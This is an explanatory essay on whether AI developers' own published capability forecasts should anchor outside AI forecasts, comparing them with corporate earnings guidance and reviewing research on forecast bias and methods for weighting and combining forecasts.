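# Should AI developers' own capability forecasts anchor AI forecasts?

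## What is company guidance, and what is its equivalent in AI?

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own future results, such as next quarter's revenue or next year's earnings. Publicly traded companies issue it to tell investors what management expects, and financial analysts weigh it when they make their own estimates. The developers of the most capable AI systems now publish similar statements about what their systems will be able to do by a given date. These statements can be called capability guidance, whether the developer words them as forecasts, goals or warnings. An analyst may start from a company's revenue forecast, and whether AI forecasters should likewise start from capability guidance depends partly on how alike the two kinds of guidance are.

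### How guidance works

Listed companies in the United States report their results every quarter in a press release, and senior managers usually then discuss them on a call with investors, according to the legal publisher Practical Law. Companies generally issue guidance in the release or on the call. They used to give it to selected analysts, who called the figures "whisper numbers", but since 2000 Regulation FD has required them to give it to all investors at the same time, according to *Earnings*, a Baruch College library guide. Guidance is still voluntary, and some companies issue only annual guidance or none at all.

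Early researchers doubted that investors would take such forecasts seriously, since managers have obvious reasons to overstate their own prospects. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller 2009) reviews the studies that followed. They consistently found that share prices moved when managers issued a forecast, whether the news was good or bad, and even when the forecast only confirmed what the market already expected. The shares of other firms in the same industry often moved too. Investors respond most to short-range forecasts, and they give more weight to precise figures and to managers who have forecast often and accurately. These findings show that investors find guidance informative, but they don't establish that it is accurate.

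Anyone can check guidance against the results a company later reports. On 26 August, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending 25 October, a range of roughly $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion. The company said this assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. Before the announcement, analysts had expected $105.4 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). On 17 November, less than twelve weeks after the forecast, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about 7% above the midpoint and well outside the range. Operating expenses matched the company's forecast of $9.2 billion.

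In August, NVIDIA also gave a longer-range forecast of about 70% revenue growth in its 2028 fiscal year. S&P Global reports that analysts had expected 44%. By November the company had raised its forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Such revisions are normal, so anyone who wants to score a forecast fairly has to record which version they are scoring.

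The quarterly tables in NVIDIA's August release are labelled "unaudited". An outside auditor examines a listed company's accounts once a year, and those annual figures are the final check on whether a forecast was right. Accounting rules also define what counts as revenue, so a company cannot easily change the meaning of its forecast afterwards. AI capabilities have no comparable rules and no auditor with a comparable role.

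### Anchors, trends and time horizons

In forecasting, an anchor is the estimate a forecaster starts from and then adjusts in light of other evidence. For example, an analyst uses guidance as an anchor when she starts from NVIDIA's guidance of $108 billion and adds a few percent because she believes the company tends to forecast low. She has chosen this starting point deliberately and can explain why.

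Psychologists also use the word "anchoring" for a bias in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which they spun a wheel of numbers rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. A forecaster who deliberately starts from a developer's date risks the same bias, because she may stay too close to that date even when she has good grounds to move.

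Besides guidance, a forecaster could use trend extrapolation as an anchor, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue. NVIDIA's revenue rose 18%, from $81.6 billion to $96.2 billion, in the quarter before its August forecast. Another 18% rise would have brought the next quarter's revenue to about $113.4 billion, closer to the actual $115.8 billion than the company's own forecast was. One quarter at one company proves very little, but it shows that a simple trend can be as accurate as an insider's forecast. A forecaster could also start from the judgement of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in open tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

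A widely used measure for extrapolating AI trends is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. If a system succeeds on half of the programming tasks that take a skilled engineer two hours, its time horizon is two hours. Its horizon for 80% success will be shorter, because the system has to succeed more reliably. If the two-hour horizon doubles every six months, simple extrapolation gives four hours after six months and eight hours after a year.

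The evaluation organisation METR has tracked this measure across successive AI systems. In the autumn of 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and arrived at 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours for 80%. The essay warns that METR's tasks are easier to check than ordinary work. As a rough conversion, it halves METR's figure to estimate the length of engineering tasks that AI could complete inside an AI company, which would turn 16 hours into 8.

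Developers sometimes cite their own time horizons, which may not be comparable with METR's. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the horizon of current models at about five hours. He based this on their matching the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, not on METR's set of tasks.

### Five kinds of statement by AI developers

AI developers do not issue capability guidance on a schedule or in a standard form. The public learns of it through official forecasts, internal goals, spending plans, executives' remarks and warnings about safety thresholds, which commit developers to very different things.

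Official forecasts are rare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with a similar official timeline. An official forecast commits the company to a belief that outsiders can check once the date has passed. But Anthropic gave no probability, and "we expect" could mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

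A dated internal goal looks similar, but it is a different sort of commitment. OpenAI (2025) announced two in a livestream on 28 October. Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, and for "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects on its own, by March 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more tentative about the intern, saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that his written recap called the 2028 system a "true automated AI researcher".

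Pachocki explained that OpenAI anticipates progress and plans around it internally, and that it was taking the somewhat unusual step of showing outsiders those plans. He said of the dates, "we absolutely may be quite wrong". Altman told viewers that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Such a goal commits a company to effort, since managers assign researchers and chips with the date in mind, but it doesn't indicate how likely the company is to meet the date. A company may choose a date it expects to miss, hoping an ambitious target will speed people up, or one it is almost sure to meet, and the wording would be the same in either case.

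Readers quickly lose this distinction. The Information, a technology news outlet, described Pachocki's goals as a "very specific prediction". The dates were specific, but the systems were less so, since in the livestream neither man gave a test that an AI research intern would have to pass. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on "well-defined research tasks", some of them long enough to keep a skilled person busy for a few days. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. The 2028 goal is still imprecise. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision. These descriptions are compatible, but they do not amount to a test. Anyone who wants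 to score the goal in 2028 will first have to restate it so that others can check whether it came true.

Chief executives also make predictions in interviews and at public events. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that within about a year it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Such remarks commit only the speaker, and usually loosely. As Redwood Research points out, the share of code that AI writes has no clear relation to how much useful work gets done. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. A chief executive's personal view can also become the company's official forecast, as it did when Anthropic took the forecast in its submission to the White House from an essay by Amodei.

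Warnings that a system is close to a safety threshold are more about the present than the future. OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, ties levels of capability to safeguards. OpenAI reports that on 7 August 2026 it confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model "may have critical cyber capabilities" under that policy. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. A threshold statement therefore commits a developer to act at once under its own rules. The restriction did set OpenAI back, but by less than that percentage suggests, because its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

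Forecasters have to infer a company's expectations about capability from its spending plans, which don't state them. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts of infrastructure, a financial obligation of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and said the company was comfortable with this given the revenue growth it thought it could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Committed money is harder to take back than words, and a company seems unlikely to accept obligations this large without expecting its systems to improve a good deal. But the inference is loose, because the same spending would make sense if AI became much more capable or if many more people paid for AI not much better than today's. It also matters which parts of a plan are obligations. Altman went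 on to describe an aspiration to build a gigawatt of capacity every week, but said "we're not committing to this yet".

Some developers are now listed companies and could also issue guidance in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's shares began trading in November after the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, makes ambitious statements about AI. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) summarises one as a plan for millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last weeks. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes another, that AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". Neither statement gives a date, so neither counts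 as capability guidance or could be shown to have come true late. The law may encourage this vagueness. US companies have some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that they identify as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

### Four ways to use a developer's date

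Suppose a forecaster is estimating when AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Her own trend extrapolation gives March 2030 (an invented date, for illustration), and OpenAI's goal is March 2028. If she uses the goal as her anchor, she starts at March 2028 and adjusts the date for stated reasons, such as a history of missed goals or the slower trend. If she treats the goal as one input among several, she might average it with her own estimate, and equal weights would give March 2029. She might instead treat the goal as an upper bound on speed. She would then keep March 2030 as her central estimate and put very little probability on any date before March 2028, because she thinks a developer is unlikely to set a goal later than the earliest date it considers possible. She could also ignore the goal and leave her forecast unchanged.

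The question is which of these uses suits capability guidance, and whether the answer depends on the kind of statement and how far away the date is. A forecaster who treated NVIDIA's revenue range as a ceiling would have ruled out the actual result, which was more than $5 billion above the top of that range. Treating guidance as an upper bound still has some intuitive appeal, since people tend to set goals that are hard to reach. Ignoring a developer's date may also be difficult. If a rigged wheel can move people's estimates by 20 percentage points, a date from OpenAI's chief scientist can presumably move them too, even among forecasters who believe they have ignored it.

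## How accurate are companies' forecasts of their own results?

NVIDIA's forecast proved much too low in the autumn of 2026. This seems to support the common view that companies forecast their own growth badly, although people who hold that view usually suspect managers of exaggerating.

Studies of large samples have found that US companies tended to set quarterly earnings forecasts slightly below what they expected to earn, whereas companies that projected their revenue several years ahead mostly fell short of their projections. The common view that companies are too optimistic is therefore about right for long-range growth plans but misleading for the next quarter. The length of the forecast explains part of the difference, but so do what managers stand to gain from a high or low figure and how far the result depends on their own decisions.

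### Quarterly forecasts are often too low on purpose

Most companies that forecast their quarterly earnings give a range. *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?* (Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker, 2013) compared 30,106 such ranges, from US firms for quarters ending between 1996 and 2010, with the earnings the firms later reported. If managers put their best estimate in the middle of the range, results should fall above and below the middle about equally often. Up to 2001 they roughly did. But from 2002 to 2010, 45.7% of results were above the top of the range, 15.9% were exactly at the top and 38.4% were below it. The median result was therefore at the top of the range, and anyone who took the middle as the company's real estimate would usually have expected too little. Only about 41% of results in those years fell inside the range.

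To compare wide ranges with narrow ones, Ciconte and colleagues scored each forecast by how far the result lay from the midpoint, in units of half the range's width:

score = (actual result − midpoint) ÷ (½ × (top − bottom))

A result at the midpoint of a company's forecast range scores 0, one at the top scores 1 and one at the bottom scores −1. The median score was 0 in 1996–2001 and 1 in 2002–2010. The same formula, applied to revenue instead of earnings, gives NVIDIA's latest quarter a score of 3.6, a large miss even for companies that usually forecast low. NVIDIA's revenue was $7.8 billion above the midpoint, and half the range was $2.16 billion.

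Managers have good reason to forecast low. Share prices tend to fall further when a company misses analysts' expectations than they rise when it beats them by the same amount, and managers can lose part of their pay or even their jobs after a miss. Suppose a manager expects earnings of $1.00 a share. If she publishes a range of $0.90 to $1.00, analysts who take the midpoint will expect $0.95, and she will beat their figure even if earnings come in slightly below $1.00. She could publish a still lower range, but if earnings then came in far above it, she might look out of touch with her business. Ciconte and colleagues think this is why managers' true expectations are near the top of their ranges and not far above them.

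The timing of the change fits this explanation. After Regulation FD, managers could steer analysts only through public forecasts. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had also made investors suspicious of companies that adjusted their reported earnings to hit a target, and issuing a cautious forecast was a safer way to hit it.

Nobody can observe what a manager truly expected, and there are other explanations. Managers might honestly underestimate their earnings, or they might adjust the accounts until the result clears the range. Ciconte and colleagues tested these explanations on 4,093 cases in which a firm issued at least two ranges for the same quarter. On average, the first range came about 110 days before the results and the last about 45 days before. In 1996–2001, many results fell below the bottom of the first range, but many were above the top of the last. Adjusted accounts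 can't explain this switch, because both ranges forecast the same reported figure. A manager's temperament can't explain it either, because it presumably doesn't change within a quarter. Managers did learn more about the quarter between the two forecasts, but that should have made the last range more accurate, not too low.

Some of the error was probably honest, though. In 2009 and 2010, about 60% of results were above the top of the forecast range, and Ciconte and colleagues suggest that managers had expected the financial crisis to hurt their companies more than it did.

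Analysts' forecasts show a similar switch from too high to too low. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001), in *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, tracked individual analysts' forecasts of US companies' annual earnings from 1983 to 1998, month by month over the year before each announcement. Until 1991, analysts were too optimistic throughout the year. From 1992 they still started too high, but by the final months they had cut their forecasts to a level that companies could beat. The pattern also held for companies that existed for the whole period, so a change in the mix of companies doesn't explain it.

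This "walk-down" was most pronounced at companies that were about to issue new shares, or whose managers sold shares of their own after the announcement. Both had become more important to managers' finances. Richardson and colleagues cite research showing that the average value of chief executives' share options grew by 683% between 1980 and 1994, while their salaries and bonuses grew by 97%. By 1997, 80% of firms also barred insiders from trading for a period before each announcement, so managers did much of their selling just after the results came out, when a pleasant surprise was worth most to them. The evidence that managers caused the walk-down is indirect, since Richardson and colleagues did not observe what managers told analysts. But analysts' own mistakes would be unlikely to depend on whether managers were about to sell.

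### Annual forecasts and overconfident managers

*CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (Hribar and Yang, 2016) studied 28,211 forecasts of annual earnings from large US companies between 2001 and 2010. It excluded quarterly forecasts because managers get frequent feedback during a quarter, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The paper also distinguished two parts of overconfidence. Over-optimistic managers expect results that are too good, while miscalibrated managers are too sure of their estimates, whether high or low, and so give ranges that are too narrow.

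Hribar and Yang measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled share options. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price. An executive who could already buy at well below the market price, but keeps waiting, is betting her own money that the shares will rise further. Hribar and Yang classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they held on to options when the shares stood on average 67% or more above the fixed price. By this test, between 36% and 51% of chief executives were overconfident in any given year. For 607 of the largest companies, Hribar and Yang also counted how often newspapers and magazines described the chief executive with words like "confident" and "optimistic", and how often with words like "cautious" and "steady".

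On both measures, the more confident chief executives were more likely to report earnings below the bottom of their own forecast range. Their forecasts were also further above the result on average, and their ranges were narrower. The correlation between the two measures is only 0.04, so at least one must be a very rough guide to who is overconfident. Still, it is reassuring that both led to the same conclusions. Hribar told the University of Iowa (2016) that overconfident managers overestimate their own influence on earnings and underestimate the chance of unexpected events, such as a turn in the business cycle.

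These results compare one group of managers with another, so they don't show that annual forecasts are too high on average. They suggest that published forecasts may come disproportionately from confident people, because chief executives whom the press described as confident were more likely to issue one. However, Hribar and Yang did not find this with their main options measure.

A confidential survey can test whether managers are still too optimistic when they have no audience. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) uses one run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta with the University of Chicago and Stanford. Senior managers of US firms, mostly finance chiefs, gave five possible figures for their own firm's sales growth over the next four quarters and a probability for each. Since nobody outside the survey would see an individual firm's answers, the managers had little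 reason to distort them.

The managers in Barrero's sample did not forecast too high on average, but their forecasts were far less accurate than they believed. The probabilities they gave implied an average error of about 4 percentage points, and the actual average was close to 18. A manager who forecast 10% growth might have expected a typical miss to mean growth of 6% or 14%, when it was more like −8% or 28%. The sample includes many private firms, so it is not a clean comparison with the published forecasts of large listed companies. But it suggests that managers don't inevitably overestimate their firms' growth, and that the optimism in some published forecasts may depend on their intended readers. Managers' excessive certainty seems to be more general, since it was about as strong at private firms as at public ones.

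Barrero also found that managers over-extrapolate, expecting current conditions to last longer than they do. For every extra percentage point of current sales growth, managers overestimated the next year's growth by another 0.2 points. If one firm is growing at 10% and another at 30%, the second firm's forecast will therefore tend to be 4 points more optimistic, relative to actual growth, than the first's. Managers of shrinking firms were too pessimistic. These errors can cancel out across the economy, which is how managers could be right on average even though those at the fastest-growing firms were predictably too optimistic.

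Managers make the same mistake in published guidance. In *Managerial Overextrapolation*, Huang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that managers put too much weight on past earnings when they forecast future ones, so companies with high current profits tend to issue guidance that they then fail to meet. The researchers tested for causation using the 2017 US tax reform and concluded that past earnings do cause the error. Management teams with more varied experience and values were less prone to the error, but demographic diversity made no difference.

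An appendix by Huang and colleagues makes it harder to defend the forecasts as a reasonable reading of the evidence. In a sample of 8,677 observations, the error was nearly twice as strong at companies whose headquarters were in areas where house prices had recently risen faster than the median. Managers can learn very little about next year's profits from local house prices. Growth in the company's own industry, which ought to be more relevant, had no clear effect. Huang and colleagues think that managers who have seen a local housing boom become more inclined to believe that any growth will continue.

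Managers can also under-react to recent news. *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, a study of forecasts that companies publish together with their latest results, reports that managers underestimate how much of an earnings surprise will last. This is compatible with over-extrapolation, because a manager may expect years of high profits to continue for too long and still treat the latest unexpected jump as temporary.

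NVIDIA's August forecast could be an example of this. It implied that quarterly growth would slow from 18% to about 12%, but growth rose to 20%. An outsider can't tell from these numbers whether the company's managers under-reacted or were deliberately cautious. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict the next result, because they would adjust the forecast upward in either case. It would matter a great deal if the company's incentives changed, because that might end deliberate caution but wouldn't correct an honest mistake.

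Managers could in principle remove such errors by studying their own records, but they seem to do this only partly. Weihong Xu, an accounting researcher at the University at Buffalo, analysed more than 11,000 quarterly observations and found that managers often underestimate what their past forecasting errors imply for their next forecast. This underestimation was worse when managers forecast further ahead, according to innovations-report's *Implications of Past Forecasting Errors Often Underestimated*. If managers don't fully correct their own errors, outsiders can benefit from recording them.

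### Growth projections several years ahead

Listed companies rarely give investors forecasts more than one or two years ahead. The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from private companies that joined the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money from investors and then looks for a private business to merge with. While persuading investors to approve a merger, a SPAC could publish projections that companies going public through an ordinary share offering would usually avoid for legal reasons.

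*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers projections from about twenty years of SPAC mergers. In 80% of the mergers, investors received at least one financial projection, and the average projection reached nearly four years ahead. Companies had met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and the share was lower for forecasts that looked further ahead.

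Many of the projections covered years that were still in the future, so Blankespoor and colleagues also compared them with the growth that similar companies had achieved. The SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year. Companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way had grown by 41% a year, and a matched group of public companies by 36%. Over four years, revenue roughly quadruples at 41% a year and grows about 22-fold at 116%. Only about 3% of recently listed companies had grown as fast as the average five-year projection.

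A few extravagant projections probably account for much of that 116%. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) covers 480 mergers announced between January 2010 and June 2022. Among the 373 companies that projected revenue for at least two years, the mean projected compound growth rate was 67.7% a year, but the median was only 39.0%, which is ambitious but not absurd.

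More ambitious projections tended to be less reliable. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021) compares projections with revenue in the two years after the merger, and reports that they were too high on average and that the gap was larger when projected growth was faster. Dambra and colleagues also found some evidence that companies with bolder projections were more likely to miss expectations in their first annual results after the merger. That link weakened when they controlled for the companies' past revenue, so it may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting for very young businesses.

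The people behind these projections had a lot to gain from optimism. A SPAC's founders typically receive a 20% stake in it, and most of what they earn depends on completing a merger. They usually have 18 to 24 months to do so before they must return the investors' money. The owners of the private company want a high price for it. Blankespoor and colleagues found that only 38% of the companies gave any guidance in the year after the merger, and that this guidance looked an average of 0.61 years ahead, or a little over seven months. The companies probably never had the ability to forecast four years ahead, but the merger gave them a reason to publish the projections anyway.

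A wish to sell shares can push a forecast in either direction, depending on whether the sale comes before or after the results come out. The managers in Richardson and colleagues' study, who apparently guided expectations down, sold just after the results, so they gained from a low target that the company had just beaten. The owners of a company that merges with a SPAC agree a price long before anyone can compare the projections with results, so they gain from high projections.

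SPAC projections combine a distant date, an unproven business and a strong motive to exaggerate. The effects of the three are hard to separate, so these projections can't show how well a mature company with nothing to sell would forecast five years ahead. But distance does seem to matter in itself, because even among SPAC companies, which all had a motive to exaggerate, the share of forecasts met was smaller for dates further ahead. Exaggeration before a sale isn't limited to SPACs. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies from 11 countries, most of which found that companies going public forecast too high. Blankespoor and colleagues also found that companies missed their forecasts by larger percentages when their SPAC's founders had not launched a series of SPACs. Founders who launch a series may be more careful about what they promise because they will need the same investors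 again, or they may just be better at choosing companies.

### What managers know that analysts don't

The obvious alternative to a company's own guidance is an outside analyst's forecast. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share and found that neither group was more accurate in every case. Managers were more accurate when the result depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, such as how to respond to unusually large inventories, spare capacity or a loss. Analysts were more accurate when a company's performance moved with macroeconomic factors such as economic growth and energy costs.

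They also expected analysts to have an advantage at the industry level, since most analysts specialise in one industry, but found no evidence of it. Managers and analysts did about equally well for companies whose results moved closely with their industry's.

The economic result may not hold in a recession. *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) reports that managers' forecasts become more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. It attributes this to managers being better placed to work out how a downturn will affect their own company. This doesn't really contradict Hutton and colleagues, because an analyst may be better at predicting how the economy will move even if the manager knows which customers will cancel their orders as a result.

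Managers reveal some of what they know when they publish a forecast. Hassell and Jennings (1986) compared managers' forecasts with the average of analysts' forecasts week by week. The managers' forecasts were more accurate than those analysts had published earlier, at the same time, or up to four weeks later. From the ninth week on, the analysts were more accurate. By then they had the manager's forecast and two months of further news, while the manager's published number had not changed.

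Analysts could have matched managers immediately by copying their forecasts, so the delay is surprising. *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy* (Trueman, 1986) offers one explanation. Revising a forecast sharply in response to new information reveals that the analyst's earlier information was poor, so analysts may not revise fully, to protect their reputations. If so, analysts know more than their published forecasts suggest, and studies of accuracy overstate the size and duration of managers' advantage.

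Competition from analysts may also have improved managers' forecasts. *The Effect of Macro Information Environment Change* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2006) compared 1,486 management forecasts from 1983–1986 with 951 from 1993–1996 and found that the later ones were more precise and more accurate. By the later period, more analysts were covering more companies, and their forecasts had improved. Baginski and colleagues argue that managers therefore had to offer better forecasts to get investors' attention. The data do not cover the years in between, or show whether the same companies improved or better forecasters replaced worse ones.

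### Which of these does a capability forecast resemble?

Managers issue their last forecast for a quarter about 45 days before the results, when much of the quarter's business has already happened. They are estimating a figure that accounting rules define, investors will check it within weeks, and they will have to forecast again next quarter. A five-year growth plan has none of these constraints. Much of the revenue will have to come from products that don't exist yet, and by the time anyone can check the plan, the people who wrote it may have sold their shares or left.

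Most capability forecasts resemble the growth plan more than quarterly guidance. In October 2025, OpenAI announced two research goals with target dates about 11 and 29 months away, and Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI looked roughly two years ahead. Those horizons are shorter than the average SPAC projection but much longer than a quarter. The developers had not yet built the systems, no outside body defined success, and neither company had a long record of similar forecasts to compare with the new one. Both companies have also needed very large sums from investors.

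Warnings about safety thresholds are an exception. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities, it already had the model and could test it, much as a company near the end of a quarter already has most of its sales figures. A forecast about a model partway through training would fall somewhere between these warnings and long-range forecasts. A developer can be well informed about a model it will release in two months and have hardly any advantage over outsiders in forecasting what AI will do in 2028, so it makes little sense to give everything it publishes the same level of trust.

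Comparing AI developers' forecasts with companies' growth plans is more useful for estimating the size of the developers' errors than their direction. SPAC projections were too high partly because high projections helped to sell the company. Forecasting an early date for powerful AI may also attract investors, but it may alarm regulators and the public, so a developer's incentives are less clear.

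Over-extrapolation may not carry over to AI developers either. Managers who assume that rapid growth will continue go wrong because growth slows down at most companies. If AI capabilities keep improving at a steady rate, a developer who makes the same assumption will forecast well, and one who expects a slowdown will predict dates that are too late. The research on companies is a good reason to put wide margins around a developer's two-year forecast, but forecasters will need AI developers' own record to judge whether such forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

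## How do analysts correct a company's guidance?

An analyst who knows that a company's forecasts tend to be too high can still use them. She can estimate their usual error, subtract it, and average the result with forecasts from other sources, giving the most weight to whichever has been most accurate. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to know whether the company's past errors will repeat and whether the other forecasts are independent of the company's own.

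### Subtracting the usual error

In an invented example, a company forecasts 30% revenue growth for next year, and its past growth forecasts have been 8 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 8 from 30 gives a corrected forecast of 22%.

The analyst could also correct in proportion. If the company's past forecasts averaged 40% and its actual growth averaged 32%, it achieved four-fifths of what it forecast, so the analyst would lower a 30% forecast to 24%. Bates and Granger, who in 1969 published a method for combining forecasts, allowed for either correction, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). With a short record, an analyst will rarely be able to tell which correction fits better.

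Either correction works well only if the errors are steady. In *Management Forecast Consistency*, Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014) illustrate this with two managers. Manager A's earnings forecasts are always three cents too low, while Manager B's are one cent too high half the time and one cent too low the other half. B is more accurate, but A is more useful to an analyst, who can add three cents to A's forecast and get the exact result but can't tell in which direction to adjust B's.

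Investors seem to correct for a chief executive's past errors when those errors are consistent. Hilary and colleagues studied 6,813 quarterly earnings forecasts from 2002 to 2010 and subtracted each chief executive's average past error from the latest forecast. They classed executives as consistent if their errors had varied less than analysts' errors over the previous two years. The correlation between the news in a corrected forecast and the change in the share price was 0.31 for consistent executives and 0.17 for the others. Once the researchers controlled for consistency, an executive's accuracy had no clear effect on how strongly share prices reacted. They needed at least six forecasts from the same chief executive within two years to measure consistency, which excluded 11,245 forecasts, more than they kept.

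The correction also depends on a company's bias continuing. Gong, Li and Wang (2011) found in *Serial Correlation in Management Earnings Forecast Errors* that, for annual forecasts made long in advance, a company that forecast too high last time was more likely to do so again. Analysts expected this but underestimated it, so they presumably corrected too little. *Do management earnings forecasts fully reflect information in past earnings changes?* reports that analysts also only half-correct for managers' under-reaction to recent changes in earnings.

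### Comparing the result with trends and similar companies

The analyst now needs something to set against the corrected forecast of 22%. Suppose that extrapolating the company's past revenue growth gives 15%.

Past sales growth is some help to an analyst predicting whether a company will keep outgrowing others, but past profit growth is almost no help. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, followed US listed companies from 1951 to 1998 and counted how many grew faster than the median company for several years in a row. If growth were pure chance, about 3.1% of companies would do this for five years running. Among companies that survived for at least ten years, 6.6% did so for sales, but only 3.4% for profits.

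Analysts can also check a company's forecast against how often similar companies have achieved the growth it predicts. When Chan and colleagues ranked companies by their profit growth over five years, a company growing 22% a year outpaced roughly four-fifths of them. The ranking leaves out companies that did not survive the five years, so such growth is probably rarer than it suggests. A company may have good reasons to forecast growth that fast, but an analyst should ask what they are. Ideally, she would compare it with companies of the same size, age and industry, although each restriction leaves fewer companies to compare.

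### Weighting the estimates

To combine 22% and 15%, the analyst needs to know how reliable each method has been. Suppose the company's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points after she subtracts their average of 8 points, and the extrapolation's errors have a standard deviation of 9 points. The standard deviation measures how widely errors scatter, and about two-thirds of errors are usually smaller than one standard deviation. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

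If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is proportional to one divided by its error variance:

weight on guidance = (1 ÷ 6²) ÷ (1 ÷ 6² + 1 ÷ 9²) = 0.69

The extrapolation gets the remaining 0.31, and the combined forecast is 0.69 × 22% + 0.31 × 15%, or about 19.8%.

These weights minimise the variance of the combined error. With a weight of *w* on the guidance, that variance is *w*² × 36 + (1 − *w*)² × 81, which is lowest when *w* is 0.69. The combined forecast then has an error standard deviation of 5.0 points, smaller than either estimate's, because independent errors partly cancel out. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces this method to Bates and Granger and notes that the combination's error variance is never larger than that of the best single forecast. That guarantee holds only if the analyst knows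 the true variances.

The analyst can add more estimates in the same way. If an estimate based on similar companies is 12% growth, with an error standard deviation of 12 points, it gets a weight of 0.15 and lowers the combined forecast to about 18.7%. A long list of estimates usually adds little, since most of the improvement comes from combining the first two or three forecasts, according to research cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*.

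**If the errors are correlated.** Managers and extrapolators often go wrong together. A recession surprises both, and managers who over-extrapolate are partly repeating the trend. The formula then needs the correlation between the two sets of errors, written ρ:

weight on guidance = (9² − ρ × 6 × 9) ÷ (6² + 9² − 2 × ρ × 6 × 9)

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general version for any number of forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on guidance rises to 0.86 and the combined forecast to 21.0%. The extrapolation adds very little because its errors are larger than the company's and mostly repeat them. At a correlation of two-thirds, the extrapolation's weight falls to zero. Above that it becomes negative, which would push the combined forecast above 22%. An analyst would need to know the correlation very precisely to justify using a negative weight.

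Ignoring the correlation also makes the forecast less accurate. If the correlation is 0.5 and the analyst still uses a weight of 0.69, her forecast has an error standard deviation of just over 6 points, slightly worse than the corrected guidance alone, while she believes it is 5.

Suppose the company has issued only two forecasts, which were 4 and 12 points too high. The average error is still 8 points, but it is now a very uncertain estimate of the company's usual bias. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of two has one of about 4.2, so the data are just about compatible with no bias. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the corrected guidance's error standard deviation from 6 to about 7.3 points and cuts the guidance's weight to 0.60, which gives a combined forecast of 19.2%.

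Even this assumes that the analyst knows the standard deviation is 6 points, which she can't estimate reliably from two errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a pair like this is compatible with a true standard deviation of anything from about 3 points to more than 100. She would do better to use the standard deviation for similar companies, and she could also use their record to help estimate the bias. If they overshoot by an average of 2 points, her best guess for this company is probably between 2 and 8. Outsiders are in much the same position with an AI developer that has published only one or two dated forecasts.

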